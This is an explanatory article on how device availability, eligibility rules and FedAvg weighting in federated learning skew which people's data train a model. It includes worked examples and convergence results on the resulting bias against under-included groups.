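# How the mix of devices and data sources in federated learning affects fairness across groups

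## How federated learning chooses the data it learns from

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. A central server sends the current model to the holders, each holder trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes, and the server combines these changes into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones is better training material for a phone keyboard or photo app than Wikipedia text or stock photographs, which differ a good deal from it. This material is also private, and training on the phone carries less privacy risk than collecting it on a server.

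Google has used federated learning to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestions for its Gboard keyboard, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) also describes production systems at Apple and Meta. The models are small by current standards. According to the paper, federated systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

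In federated learning, a client is a data holder that trains a model locally. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other user devices, possibly billions of them. Only a fraction are available at any moment, and each will probably train a given model at most once. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. There are typically between 2 and 100 of them, they are almost always online, and the server can identify each one. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) points out that the settings also differ in whom the model affects. A phone's owner both supplies the data and uses the model, whereas a hospital supplies the data and its patients are affected by the model's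 decisions.

In federated learning, a model learns from the data on the clients that take part in training, and a series of technical rules determines which clients take part. A company that gathers a dataset centrally can look through it and notice that rural users or older people are missing, but in federated learning nobody assembles a dataset to look through.

### One phone, one round

In each round of training, the server picks some clients, the clients train the model, and the server combines their updates. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system in enough detail to follow a single phone through a round.

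Suppose a phone's keyboard app has stored some recent typing as training examples. The phone's operating system starts the training software only when, broadly, the phone is idle, charging and on wi-fi. The software then reports to the server that it is ready. Tens of thousands of phones may do so in the same period, but the server needs only a few hundred, so it randomly selects from those connected and tells the rest when to try again.

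A selected phone downloads the current model and a plan, a file of instructions for the computation. It works through its stored examples in small batches and adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the prediction error, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. If the owner picks up the phone halfway through, the software stops and the round continues without that phone. Otherwise the phone uploads the change in the parameters, along with a count that reflects how much data it trained on. Google can add a cryptographic step called secure aggregation, which ensures that the server can read only the sum of many phones' updates. Once enough phones have reported, the server averages their updates into a new model. If too few report in time, it abandons the round.

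Bonawitz and colleagues reported that one Gboard next-word model trained on data from 1.5 million users over five days, in 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each. That is about 500 users a round if nobody took part twice.

The averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. Daly and colleagues still ranked it and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice eight years later. Write $S_t$ for the set of clients whose updates count in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the model that client $k$ ends up with after local training. The new shared model is

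$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

Suppose three phones send updates trained on 800, 150 and 50 examples, so their weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If training moved a parameter to 2.0 on the first phone and to 1.0 on the other two, the new value is 1.8. A plain average would have given 1.33.

The weighting follows from McMahan and colleagues' goal of minimising the average error over all training examples. Each example counts once, so the owner of the first phone counts sixteen times as much as the owner of the third. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, instead aims for a plain average over every client in the target population, meaning everyone the model is meant to serve, whether or not they ever train it. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, noted that weighting by examples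 can tilt the model towards devices with much data, while equal weighting can tilt it towards the most common kinds of device. Under either rule, a phone outside $S_t$ has a weight of zero.

### Starting more phones than the round needs

Some phones that start a round never finish it because they are unplugged, lose their connection or are too slow. A client that returns its update late, because of a slow processor, a slow network or a lot of data, is called a straggler. A server that waited for every straggler would be idle most of the time.

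The usual answer is over-selection: start more clients than necessary and discard the slowest. Avent and colleagues give the arithmetic. If the server needs $M$ reports and expects a fraction $d$ of clients to fail or run late, it starts

$$M' = \frac{M}{1-d}$$

of them. For 100 reports at $d = 0.23$ the formula gives 100/0.77, or about 130 phones. The round can then lose 30 of them and still succeed, and a 31st loss ends it.

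Google's system typically started with 130% of its target number of phones. Bonawitz and colleagues put average drop-out between 6% and 10%, so 107 to 112 phones would have been enough for 100 reports. The other extra phones let the server leave out the slowest ones.

Closing a round as soon as the server has enough reports favors fast devices. Suppose the server needs 100 reports and starts 65 fast phones and 65 slow ones. If no phone breaks down and every fast phone finishes before any slow one, the first 100 reports come from all 65 fast phones and 35 of the slow ones. The share of slow phones falls from half of those started to 35% of those counted, even though the server chose the phones at random.

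A server doesn't have to use only the first reports to arrive. Avent and colleagues mention that it could wait for late reports up to a maximum time. According to Daly and colleagues, Meta's production system handles slow clients asynchronously, without requiring all the clients in a round to stay in sync.

### Fair to clients, fair to groups

Whether this is unfair depends on how one measures fairness, and most research has measured it differently from how a general reader would expect.

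Li and colleagues defined fairness at the client level, meaning across devices. They considered one model fairer than another if its accuracy was more uniform across the devices in the network, and they measured this mainly by the variance in accuracy. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and found that the dominant definition of fair performance was similar performance across clients or groups of clients. The alternative is to compare people grouped by, for example, income, region or age, and measure the group gap, which is the difference in the model's performance between those groups.

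Equal accuracy across clients does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups, or vice versa. Suppose ten hospitals train a diagnostic model together, each with 80 patients from group A and 20 from group B, and the model is right for 95% of A and 70% of B. At each hospital, it correctly diagnoses 76 A patients and 14 B patients, so its accuracy is 90% at all ten. Client-level fairness is perfect, even though accuracy differs by 25 percentage points between the groups. Conversely, if half the phones in a rich district get 95% accuracy and half get 75%, and the same is true in a poor district, then individual phones differ by 20 points while average accuracy is the same in both districts.

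Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) compared training for the worst-off client with training for the worst-off group in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*. They proved that the two give the same result if every group has at least one client that holds only that group's data. In their simulations with 40 clients, a method that protects the worst-off client matched one that protects the worst-off group only when each client held data from a single group.

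A phone with one owner seems to fit that case, so client-level fairness may also help groups in the cross-device setting. However, the proof assumes that a group's data follow the same pattern on every client, and two people of the same age and income can type very differently. Avent and colleagues also observe that people and devices often do not match one to one, especially outside Western countries.

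Other fairness measures raise the same difficulty. *pFedFair* (2025) examines demographic parity, the requirement that a model give favourable outcomes to different groups at equal rates, and notes that parity within each client can differ from overall parity when clients have different data. *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning* (2021) applies one measure of disparity to existing clients, to groups defined by an attribute such as gender, and to clients that were absent from training. Including absent clients is important because people who never help train the model may still have to use it.

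The terms for fairness in federated learning are not settled. In *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) use "client-level fairness" to mean equal participation and "performance distribution fairness" to mean uniform accuracy. A paper may therefore report success on "fairness" without covering income, age or region.

### What the 2019 survey predicted

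When McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning in 2016, they recognized that device availability might bias the data. They noted that speakers of American English probably plug in their phones at different times from speakers of British English, but left the problem outside the scope of their work. Avent and colleagues later listed connection type and quality, device type, location, activity patterns and local dataset size as factors that determine which clients train. They asked how much this selection affects the fairness of the resulting model and how to mitigate the effect.

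They also describe specific ways it could happen. The table arranges these by the stage at which each would occur. The last row combines their warning about unweighted averaging with Li and colleagues' point about common devices.

| Factor | Stage | Group expected to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Owning no device | Before enrolment | People who cannot afford one and so supply no data |
| Charging hours and shift work | Starting the round | People who charge when most others do, or when too few others do |
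| Processor speed | Keeping the update | Owners of older phones, who probably have lower incomes |
| Latency | Keeping the update | Regions and populations with slow networks or devices |
| Memory use and interruptions | Keeping the update | Owners of phones that stop the training job early |
| Much local data, so long training | Keeping the update | Heavy users of the app |
| Little local data, so a small weight | Averaging | Light users of the app |
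| Equal weights for all clients | Averaging | Owners of uncommon kinds of device |

Avent and colleagues name two biases in the middle of the table. Selection bias affects which phones enter a round, and it depends on when a phone is available and how many others are available at the same time. Survival bias affects whose updates the server keeps once the round is running, and it favours phones that are idle or have good connections, fast processors or small datasets. Drawing at random from the connected phones removes neither bias. A phone that is unavailable at that hour cannot be selected, and in the comparison of fast and slow phones, the slow ones lost ground even though the draw was random.

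Before a phone can participate in federated learning, it must be enrolled, meaning that the server can reach it for training. Enrolment depends on the phone's hardware, software and region, and on its owner's consent. Morishita writes a client's inclusion probability, the chance that its update counts in a round, as the probability that it is enrolled times the probability that an enrolled client participates. To participate, the server must start training on the phone and then keep its update. Because these probabilities multiply, modest differences at each stage can produce a large difference in inclusion. Suppose 90% of new phones and 50% of old ones are enrolled, the server starts training on both kinds equally often, and it keeps 95% of updates from new phones and 60% from old ones. Leaving out the equal chance of being started, the products are 0.855 and 0.30, so a new phone is nearly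 three times as likely as an old one to contribute to the model in any round. Morishita argues that researchers have paid far less attention to enrolment than to participation, and that correcting participation alone leaves the model trained for the wrong population.

Avent and colleagues make opposite predictions about shift work. In their chapter on fairness, they expect phones that connect when few others do, such as those of night-shift workers, to be over-represented. In their chapter on systems, they expect phones available only at the quietest or only at the busiest times to be under-represented.

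A night-shift worker whose phone charges at a quiet hour could count for too much in one model and too little in another, depending on how many other phones are available. Suppose each round needs 130 phones to start. If 13,000 are available, each has a 1% chance of selection; if 1,300 are available, the chance rises to 10%. But if only 100 are available, the round cannot start, and none of them can contribute. An app with tens of millions of users may never have too few phones available, while an app with a small user base in one time zone may have too few every afternoon.

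Heavy users are also subject to two opposing effects. Their phones take longer to train, so a server that discards stragglers tends to lose their updates. Avent and colleagues give the example of a ranking model that gets too little training from its most engaged users. FedAvg has the opposite effect because it weights each update the server keeps by the number of examples behind it. When the server keeps both updates, a phone holding 1,000 examples counts ten times as much as one holding 100. If the server keeps the first phone's updates half as often as the second's, the first still has about five times the influence over many rounds. Their influence is roughly equal only when the server keeps the first phone's updates a tenth as often. Limiting the data stored on each phone reduces both effects. Bonawitz and colleagues recommended such limits to app developers, and McMahan and colleagues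 capped each client at 5,000 words in their largest experiment.

Different factors can also push the same person's chance of being included in opposite directions. Someone with a new phone who sends hundreds of messages a day is more likely to be included because the phone has a fast processor, but less likely because training on that many messages takes longer. The list of routes doesn't show which effect is larger.

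All of these are predictions. Avent and colleagues wrote "may" throughout, and said that a systematic study of the bias in realistic settings had yet to be done. A factor can create a gap between groups only if it correlates with group membership, it changes how often or how heavily a group counts in training, and that group's data differ in a way that matters to the model. If owners of old and new phones type in much the same way, for example, a server could exclude every old phone from training and the keyboard would still work about as well for everyone.

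Avent and colleagues suggested measuring how often each device contributes as a proxy for bias, since the rate would be the same for all devices in an unbiased system. This measure is practical but imperfect, because it would flag unequal participation that does no harm and miss people who have no device. Accuracy is a better measure, but evaluation usually runs on the same platform as training, so the phones that could not train the model are often also missing when developers test it.

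## Theory: when uneven participation changes what the model learns

Unequal inclusion biases a model only if it goes together with differences in people's data, and a short derivation makes this condition exact.

### The objective that training minimises

Number the clients in the target population from 1 to $N$. Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the loss, a measure of error, that a model with parameters $\theta$ has on client $i$'s data. A developer who wants every client to count equally is looking for the $\theta$ that minimises

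$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta).$$

The server has no access to $F$. It only receives updates, and client $i$'s update counts in a given round with probability $p_i$. Each update moves the model roughly in the direction that lowers that client's own loss, which is minus the gradient $\nabla f_i$. Over many rounds client $i$ therefore pulls on the model in proportion to $p_i$, and training settles where the pulls cancel, at $\sum_i p_i \nabla f_i(\theta) = 0$. This is the condition for a minimum of a different function:

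$$F_{\text{sel}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i p_i f_i(\theta)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, prove a version of this result in which the server also multiplies each client's update by a fixed weight, so that this weight times the client's participation probability replaces $p_i$. They assume that each client participates at random with a constant probability and that the learning rates are suitable.

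Suppose a model consists of a single number. The best value is 0 for group A, which is 60% of the population, and 10 for group B, which is the other 40%. The loss is the squared distance from the best value. If everyone counts equally, the optimum is the weighted average, 4, which gives A a loss of 16 and B a loss of 36.

Suppose that all of A's clients enrol, and each participates in a given round with probability 0.5. B's clients enrol with probability 0.5 and, once enrolled, participate with probability 0.4. The probability that a client is included in a round is therefore 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. A's updates make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the possible total and B's make up 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so B supplies 21% of the updates received instead of 40%. The optimum falls from 4 to about 2.1, which raises B's loss from 36 to about 62 and lowers A's from 16 to about 4.

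The formula only approximates FedAvg, because FedAvg divides by the number of clients that participate in each round. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, use a similar example with two clients, whose best values are 0 and 100. With availabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the formula gives 28.6, but FedAvg's result averages 25, because a client that participates alone determines that round's entire update. The difference is negligible with hundreds of clients in a round.

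### When the optimum stays put

Subtracting the gradient of $F$ from the gradient of $F_{\text{sel}}$ gives

$$\nabla F_{\text{sel}}(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(p_i, \nabla f_i(\theta)\big)}{\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average inclusion probability and the covariance runs over clients. At the target population's optimum $\nabla F$ is zero. So that point is also an optimum for the selected population only if inclusion is uncorrelated with the clients' gradients there. In the example, the gradients at 4 are 8 for A and −12 for B. The covariance is 1.44 and $\bar p$ is 0.38, which leaves a slope of 3.8, and training carries on downhill to 2.1.

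If everyone's inclusion probability is 0.2, the covariance is zero. The expected total of the updates shrinks, which makes training slower or noisier, but B still supplies 40% of that total, so training ends at 4.

Unequal inclusion probabilities can be harmless too. Suppose half of each group owns old phones, which have a 0.2 probability of inclusion, and the other half owns new phones, which have a 0.5 probability. The average is 0.35 in both groups, so the optimum remains at 4.

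Uneven participation skews the model more when clients' data differ more. *FedeRage* (2026) includes a small simulation of clients with very different data. Three clients participated with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. FedAvg fitted the three frequent clients and lost accuracy on the other two.

### What example counts add

So far each update has counted equally, but FedAvg usually weights each update by the number of examples the client trained on. If A's clients hold 100 examples each and B's hold 50, the groups' weights become 0.30 × 100 = 30 and 0.08 × 50 = 4. B's share drops to 12%, the optimum falls to about 1.2, and B's loss rises to about 78.

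Selection causes only part of this shift. If everyone took part, weighting by examples would already put the optimum at 2.5, which a developer who wants each example to count equally would consider correct. Unequal selection then moves the optimum from 2.5 to 1.2.

Dataset size can count twice toward a client's influence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, point out that a client with more data takes more training steps in a round, so its update is larger even before the server weights it. For losses like the one here, they prove that with a small learning rate, FedAvg weights each client by its number of steps as well as its dataset size. If every client goes through its data once in batches of ten, A's clients take ten steps, B's take five, and B's share falls to about 6%.

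| What determines a client's influence | Optimum | A's loss | B's loss | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; everyone counts equally | 4.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| Inclusion probability | 2.1 | 4.4 | 62.3 | 27.6 |
| Inclusion and number of examples | 1.2 | 1.4 | 77.9 | 32.0 |
| Inclusion, examples and training steps | 0.6 | 0.4 | 87.9 | 35.4 |

### Two stages of selection

Morishita lets the two factors in the inclusion probability depend on different information. Enrolment depends only on traits that a client has beforehand, written $Z_i$, such as phone model and region. Participation in round $r$ depends on those traits and also on conditions just before the round, $X_{i,r}$, such as battery state, local time and recent connectivity:

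$$p_{i,r} = \pi^{\text{enrol}}(Z_i) \times \pi^{\text{part}}(Z_i, X_{i,r}).$$

The product relies on the assumption that, given a client's prior traits, its later battery level or connection is unrelated to whether it enrolled. This seems reasonable for an enrollment rule such as a minimum amount of memory. It is less obvious for consent, since someone with an unreliable connection may decline for that reason, and region and phone model only partly capture connection quality.

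The separation matters because a server can observe participation among enrolled clients but may have no information about individual clients who never enrolled. If the server corrects perfectly for B's lower participation but ignores enrolment, B's effective share rises from 21% to 25%, the optimum moves from 2.1 to 2.5, and B's loss is still 56. Most of the damage in this example comes from the half of B that never enrolled.

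The example also assumes that B's enrolled clients resemble the rest of B. If mainly clients with better phones enrol, and their data are closer to A's, the optimum moves further from what B as a whole needs.

### The bias floor

A server that knew every $p_{i,r}$ could divide each update by it and recover the target objective, but in practice it has to use an estimate, $\hat p_{i,r}$. Morishita measures the error by the ratio $p_{i,r}/\hat p_{i,r}$, which is 1 when the estimate is right. Let $\epsilon_w$ be a bound on how far the ratio strays from 1 for any client in any round. Morishita proves that after $R$ rounds the expected excess loss over the best possible model, $F^\star$, satisfies

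$$\mathbb{E}[F(\theta_R) - F^\star] \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{V}{\mu R} + h_0 e^{-cR} + \frac{\epsilon_w^2 G^2}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $V$ collects the noise from drawing clients and examples at random, $h_0$ is the excess loss at the start, and $c$ is a positive constant. The terms containing them shrink as training goes on. The remaining term does not depend on $R$, and Morishita calls it the bias floor.

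$G$ measures gradient heterogeneity, roughly how large individual clients' gradients still are at the model that is best for the population. If all clients had the same data, these gradients would all be zero and $G$ could be zero. The constant $\mu$ comes from strong convexity, the assumption that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. When $\mu$ is larger, the same gradient error shifts the lowest point of the loss less.

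Training for more rounds averages out random variation in which devices participate, but it doesn't correct for a group participating less often throughout. In the example, more rounds therefore bring the model closer to 2.1 but no closer to 4.

The example also shows the effect of the squares in the formula. At 2.1, the population's average loss exceeds its minimum by 3.6. If B's best value were 20 instead of 10, the excess would be four times as large, 14.4. If the server instead raised B's share from 21% to about 31%, closing half the gap, the excess would drop to a quarter, 0.9.

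Morishita also shows that no better proof could remove the floor. In the example, two clients have losses $\frac{\mu}{2}(\theta-a)^2$ and $\frac{\mu}{2}(\theta+a)^2$, so the best shared value is 0, but their weights are $1+\epsilon_w$ and $1-\epsilon_w$, which moves the optimum to $\epsilon_w a$. Since $G = \mu a$ here, the excess loss is exactly $\epsilon_w^2G^2/2\mu$, which matches the floor up to a constant factor. This lower bound applies to any method that ends up minimising the wrongly weighted objective, including one that corrects for participation but not enrolment.

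The upper bound can be pessimistic, however. If exactly half of every group enrols and the server ignores enrolment, the ratio is 0.5 for everyone and $\epsilon_w$ is 0.5, so the formula gives a positive floor. But the optimum has not moved, because a factor common to all clients cancels. A low overall enrolment rate does not shift the optimum unless enrolment also varies between clients with different data.

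The theorem also requires $\epsilon_w$ to be at most one half and every client to have some minimum chance of inclusion above zero. It therefore does not cover people who own no device or whose phones can never enrol. The selected-population objective can still represent them by setting $p_i = 0$. If nobody in B could enrol, the optimum would be 0 and B's loss would be 100.

### Uneven participation over time

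Earlier convergence results concern clients that are already enrolled. They allow participation patterns more complicated than a fixed probability of taking part, and they help distinguish patterns that bias the model from those that only slow its convergence.

Wang and Ji (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation*, allow any pattern of participation, including clients that disappear for long stretches. They modify FedAvg so that the server amplifies the accumulated update every $P$ rounds. The error goes to zero if every client has the same average weight over each such window. It also goes to zero for several kinds of random participation with equal expected weights, provided the window grows with the length of training. Phones that train only while charging at night are therefore no problem in principle, as long as they all have the same average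 weight over each window. If the averages differ, the error bound includes a term proportional to the squared differences times the squared divergence between clients' gradients, much like Morishita's floor.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, study a rule that many deployed systems use for privacy, that a client that has taken part must wait at least a set number of rounds before taking part again. They prove that FedAvg retains a bias that depends on how unequal the clients' long-run shares of participation are, and that this bias is absent when all clients are equally available. Waiting makes the shares more equal. Suppose a server picks one of three clients per round, with availabilities in the ratio 6:3:1. Without waiting, they supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the updates. If each has to sit out one round after taking part,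 the shares become 44%, 39% and 17%. If each has to sit out two, they take turns and supply a third each. But a long wait leaves few clients eligible at any moment, which can slow training badly, and it does nothing for devices that never enrolled.

Training speed can also conflict with representativeness. In *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability*, Rodio, Faticanti and colleagues (2023) split their bound on the total error into two parts, one from incomplete training and one from bias. Giving rarely available clients extra weight reduces the bias but can slow convergence, so over a few hundred rounds the biased model may have the lower total error. Their algorithm may therefore ignore clients that are rarely available and whose availability is strongly correlated over time. This can make sense for average accuracy, but it is worrying if those clients belong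 mostly to one group.

Sometimes designers bias client selection deliberately. In *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020), later published as *Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), Cho, Wang and Joshi analysed selection that favours clients on which the model currently does badly. In their experiments, this made training up to three times faster than random selection. Their bound includes a term that does not vanish with more training and is proportional to the local-global gap, $\Gamma$, which is the average loss of the best shared model minus the average loss if each client had its own best model. In the two-group example, $\Gamma$ is 24, and the bias would favour B, the group with the higher loss at 4.

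| Result | Pattern of participation | Main assumptions about the loss | What remains after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Any selection rule | Smooth, strongly convex, bounded gradients | Bias that grows with $\Gamma$ and the skew of selection |
| Wang and Ji, 2022 | Any | Smooth, bounded divergence between clients' gradients | Nothing if average weights even out |
| Rodio and colleagues | Correlated across time and clients | Smooth, strongly convex | Bias that grows with differences in weights and data |
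| Sun and colleagues | Unequal availability with a minimum wait | Smooth, bounded gradients and divergence | Bias that grows with inequality in participation |
| Morishita | Enrolment, then participation | Smooth, strongly convex, bounded heterogeneity | $\epsilon_w^2G^2/\mu$, up to a constant |

Most of these authors assume that the pattern of availability is stable or evens out. Xiang and colleagues let each client's probability of being available vary unpredictably and occasionally fall to zero, as long as its average over some window stays above a minimum. They argue that fluctuation alone can hurt FedAvg. In a test with 100 clients that all had the same probability at any moment, accuracy fell by more than 10% when they made availability fluctuate more. But under their formula, greater fluctuation also lowers average availability, from 9% to 5% in this test, so the test does not isolate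 the effect of fluctuation.

### Whose loss rises

Strong convexity describes neural networks poorly because their loss has many valleys. Morishita assumes it to be able to state the gap between the trained model and the best one directly. Wang and Ji (2022) and Sun and colleagues do not assume it, and their guarantees concern the size of the gradient, which indicates whether training has reached a point where the loss is flat. Such a point need not be the best model, so none of these results gives the size of the bias in a real keyboard model.

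The results also concern average loss, which does not show which group is harmed. In the example, the average rises by 3.6 when the optimum moves from 4 to 2.1. It would rise by the same amount if A were the under-included group and the optimum moved up to 5.9, where A's loss would be 35 and B's 17. Identifying the harmed group requires computing each group's loss separately.

Representative participation does not make the groups' losses equal either. At 4, the target population's optimum, B's loss is more than twice A's because B is smaller. Both groups would have a loss of 25 at a value of 5, but weighting them by population share would not give that value. Correcting for selection restores the compromise that the developer intended, but does not establish that the compromise is fair.

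### When one model can fit both groups

The example forces a compromise because the model has only one parameter. Suppose instead that it has two, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and that a feature of the input, such as the language of the text, determines which one is used. The selected objective is then proportional to $0.30\,\theta_A^2 + 0.08\,(\theta_B - 10)^2$, which is minimized at $\theta_A = 0$ and $\theta_B = 10$ for any positive weights. In Cho and colleagues' terms, $\Gamma$ is zero and there is no lasting bias.

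Experiments with large neural networks support the same conclusion. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, gave some training examples more weight than others. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded if the network could classify every training example correctly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation. Byrd and Lipton also found that some common training techniques, including a penalty on large parameters, partly restored the effect of the weights.

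This reassurance may not extend far to phones. The weights lose their influence only late in training, whereas a phone may train a given model only once and briefly. Suppose both numbers in the two-number model start at 5 and each round moves them by 0.05 times the gradient. After 50 rounds with the unequal inclusion probabilities, A's loss is about 0.01 and B's is 3.0. With representative participation, B's loss would be 0.4. With the unequal probabilities, B's loss is also below 0.01 after 200 rounds, so a developer who stops early would find a gap that more training would remove.

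A flexible model can also fit the few B clients it trained on and still do worse for the rest of B, because its training data covered less of the variety among them. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error as a function of both the total number of training examples and the number from that group. The size of this effect varies by task. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others, and relates the difference to how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation.

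A more flexible model cannot help where the groups need different answers to identical inputs. If groups A and B type the same words but continue them differently, and nothing else in the input distinguishes the groups, the best single prediction still depends on who took part in training.

A more flexible model may also narrow the pool of clients, because larger models need more memory. Kairouz and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that compressing models had helped broaden the range of clients that could train. A developer who enlarges the model to fit both groups may therefore exclude the phones that hold one group's data.

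## Who can enrol: eligibility rules and access to phones and networks

A phone can help train a model only if it passes checks set by the operator. Some checks concern lasting facts, such as the phone's memory, software and language, or its owner's consent. Others concern its current state, such as whether it is charging and on wi-fi. A phone that is charged on wi-fi only every third night will still pass about ten times a month. If the owner has no wi-fi at home, the phone may never pass, so a network rule can exclude that person as permanently as a memory rule would.

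### What the operators require

*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes which phones could help train a Gboard model that decides whether to show a search suggestion. A phone had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network, which usually means wi-fi. It also needed at least 2 GB of memory, Android 5.0 or later, and a language setting of US or Canadian English. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), about Gboard's next-word model, lists the same conditions for memory, charging, idleness and network. Phones also had to be in North America and run Gboard 7.3 or later with the US English model. Google chose these criteria for Gboard, and the federated learning platform itself does not require them.

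The production system that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019 still required phones to have at least 2 GB of memory. Phones also had to pass an Android check that the device and app were genuine, which makes it harder for an attacker to send false updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that owners can switch federated learning off in Gboard's settings.

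Apple's rules are similar. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that accepts only genuine devices that are plugged in, idle and on an unmetered network, and whose owners have opted in to data collection. A task can add conditions on the type of device or the version of its operating system. Some training also requires data that not every phone has. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model that picks which app should handle a request to Apple's virtual assistant. A phone needed at least one valid example to take part, and phones recorded examples only when their owners gave explicit feedback.

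Meta uses the same rules as Google on idleness, charging and network connection. *PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applied these rules to nearly 100 million Android phones, and its server offers a phone only tasks whose models the phone can train.

Google's newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), still requires a phone to be on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Instead of training the model itself, the phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them to servers with special hardware that stops the operator from reading the data. For a Japanese keyboard model, the new system used data from 17.8 million uploads, whereas the old one had drawn on 8.5 million phones. The new system still excludes phones that are never plugged in while on wi-fi.

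### How many phones the rules leave

*FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for deciding whether federated learning would suit LinkedIn's products. One of the platform's tools applies proposed eligibility rules to records of how people use LinkedIn's mobile app, and the paper gives a count of who would qualify.

| Condition | Devices that met it |
|---|---|
| Connected to wi-fi | 70% |
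| Battery at 80% or more | 34% |
| Operating system released since September 2019 | 93% |
| All three | 22% |

The battery condition excludes the most devices, but its effect is the most temporary of the three. Most phones go above 80% at some point while they charge, so over a month far more than 22% of devices would probably qualify at least once. The software condition removes only 7%, but a phone too old to run the new version fails it every day.

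These figures do not show whose phones fail the conditions. The share meeting all three is almost exactly the product of the separate shares (0.70 × 0.34 × 0.93 = 0.22). The overlap would probably be larger if the same well-off users had both wi-fi and new software. Either the conditions are unrelated among LinkedIn's users, or the match comes from how the team combined its data. The team had battery and wi-fi readings for only some of the app's use, so for its simulations it estimated how likely a phone was to meet each condition at a given time. It then kept or dropped each session at random, weighted by those estimates. If the conditions mainly exclude poorer users, the simulations cannot reproduce that pattern, because the random selection ignores who owns the phone.

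For an advertising model, LinkedIn's team also assumed that the app had to be open on the screen, because a phone's operating system may shut down heavy work in the background. This favours people who keep the app open for long stretches. Google, Apple and Meta instead require an idle phone, which favours people who leave their phones alone while charging, so the same person could pass one company's rules and fail another's.

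Testing can further narrow the pool of eligible devices. LinkedIn observed nearly 8,000 types of device among its app's users, and its team measured training on 27. Developers use such measurements to list the devices and software versions that can train without problems. If a developer admits only phones that resemble the tested ones, owners of rare models are excluded even when their phones are powerful enough.

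### Whom each rule probably removes

| Rule | Who uses it | Group it probably removes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 GB of memory | Gboard, 2018–2019 | Owners of old or cheap phones | Inferred |
| Recent operating system or app | Google, LinkedIn, some Apple tasks | Owners of phones that no longer get updates | LinkedIn counted the devices, but not by owner |
| Unmetered network or wi-fi | All four companies | People who rely on mobile data | LinkedIn counted the devices, but not by owner |
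| Charging or high battery | All four companies | People with unreliable electricity or worn batteries | LinkedIn counted the devices, but not by owner |
| Idle | Google, Apple, Meta | People whose phones are rarely out of use | Inferred |
| Genuine device and app | Google, Apple | Owners of phones with modified software | Inferred |
| Language or country | Gboard | Speakers of other languages, and users abroad | Follows from the rule |
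| Consent | Google, Apple | Unknown | None |
| Stored examples | Google, Apple | People who rarely use the feature | Google found that most available phones that sent nothing had no eligible data |

None of the companies' papers breaks down the removed phones by their owners' income, age or sex. The companies do expect some of these effects. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that most people in some countries rarely have access to an unmetered network. Yang and colleagues made a similar point about electricity and networks in developing countries, but they relied on general reports from 2009 and 2012 and did not count Gboard phones.

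In richer countries, the network rule probably falls hardest on people who use a phone plan instead of home broadband, who tend to have lower incomes. A phone must also meet all the rules at the same time. Someone whose only wi-fi is at work or in a library may connect every day but seldom leave the phone there charging and unused.

Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that restricting training to people who opted in may introduce bias, as may their rules on power and networks. It is harder to predict which groups the opt-in rule will underrepresent. If older people are less likely to opt in, the model will learn less from them, but young people could equally be the ones who refuse.

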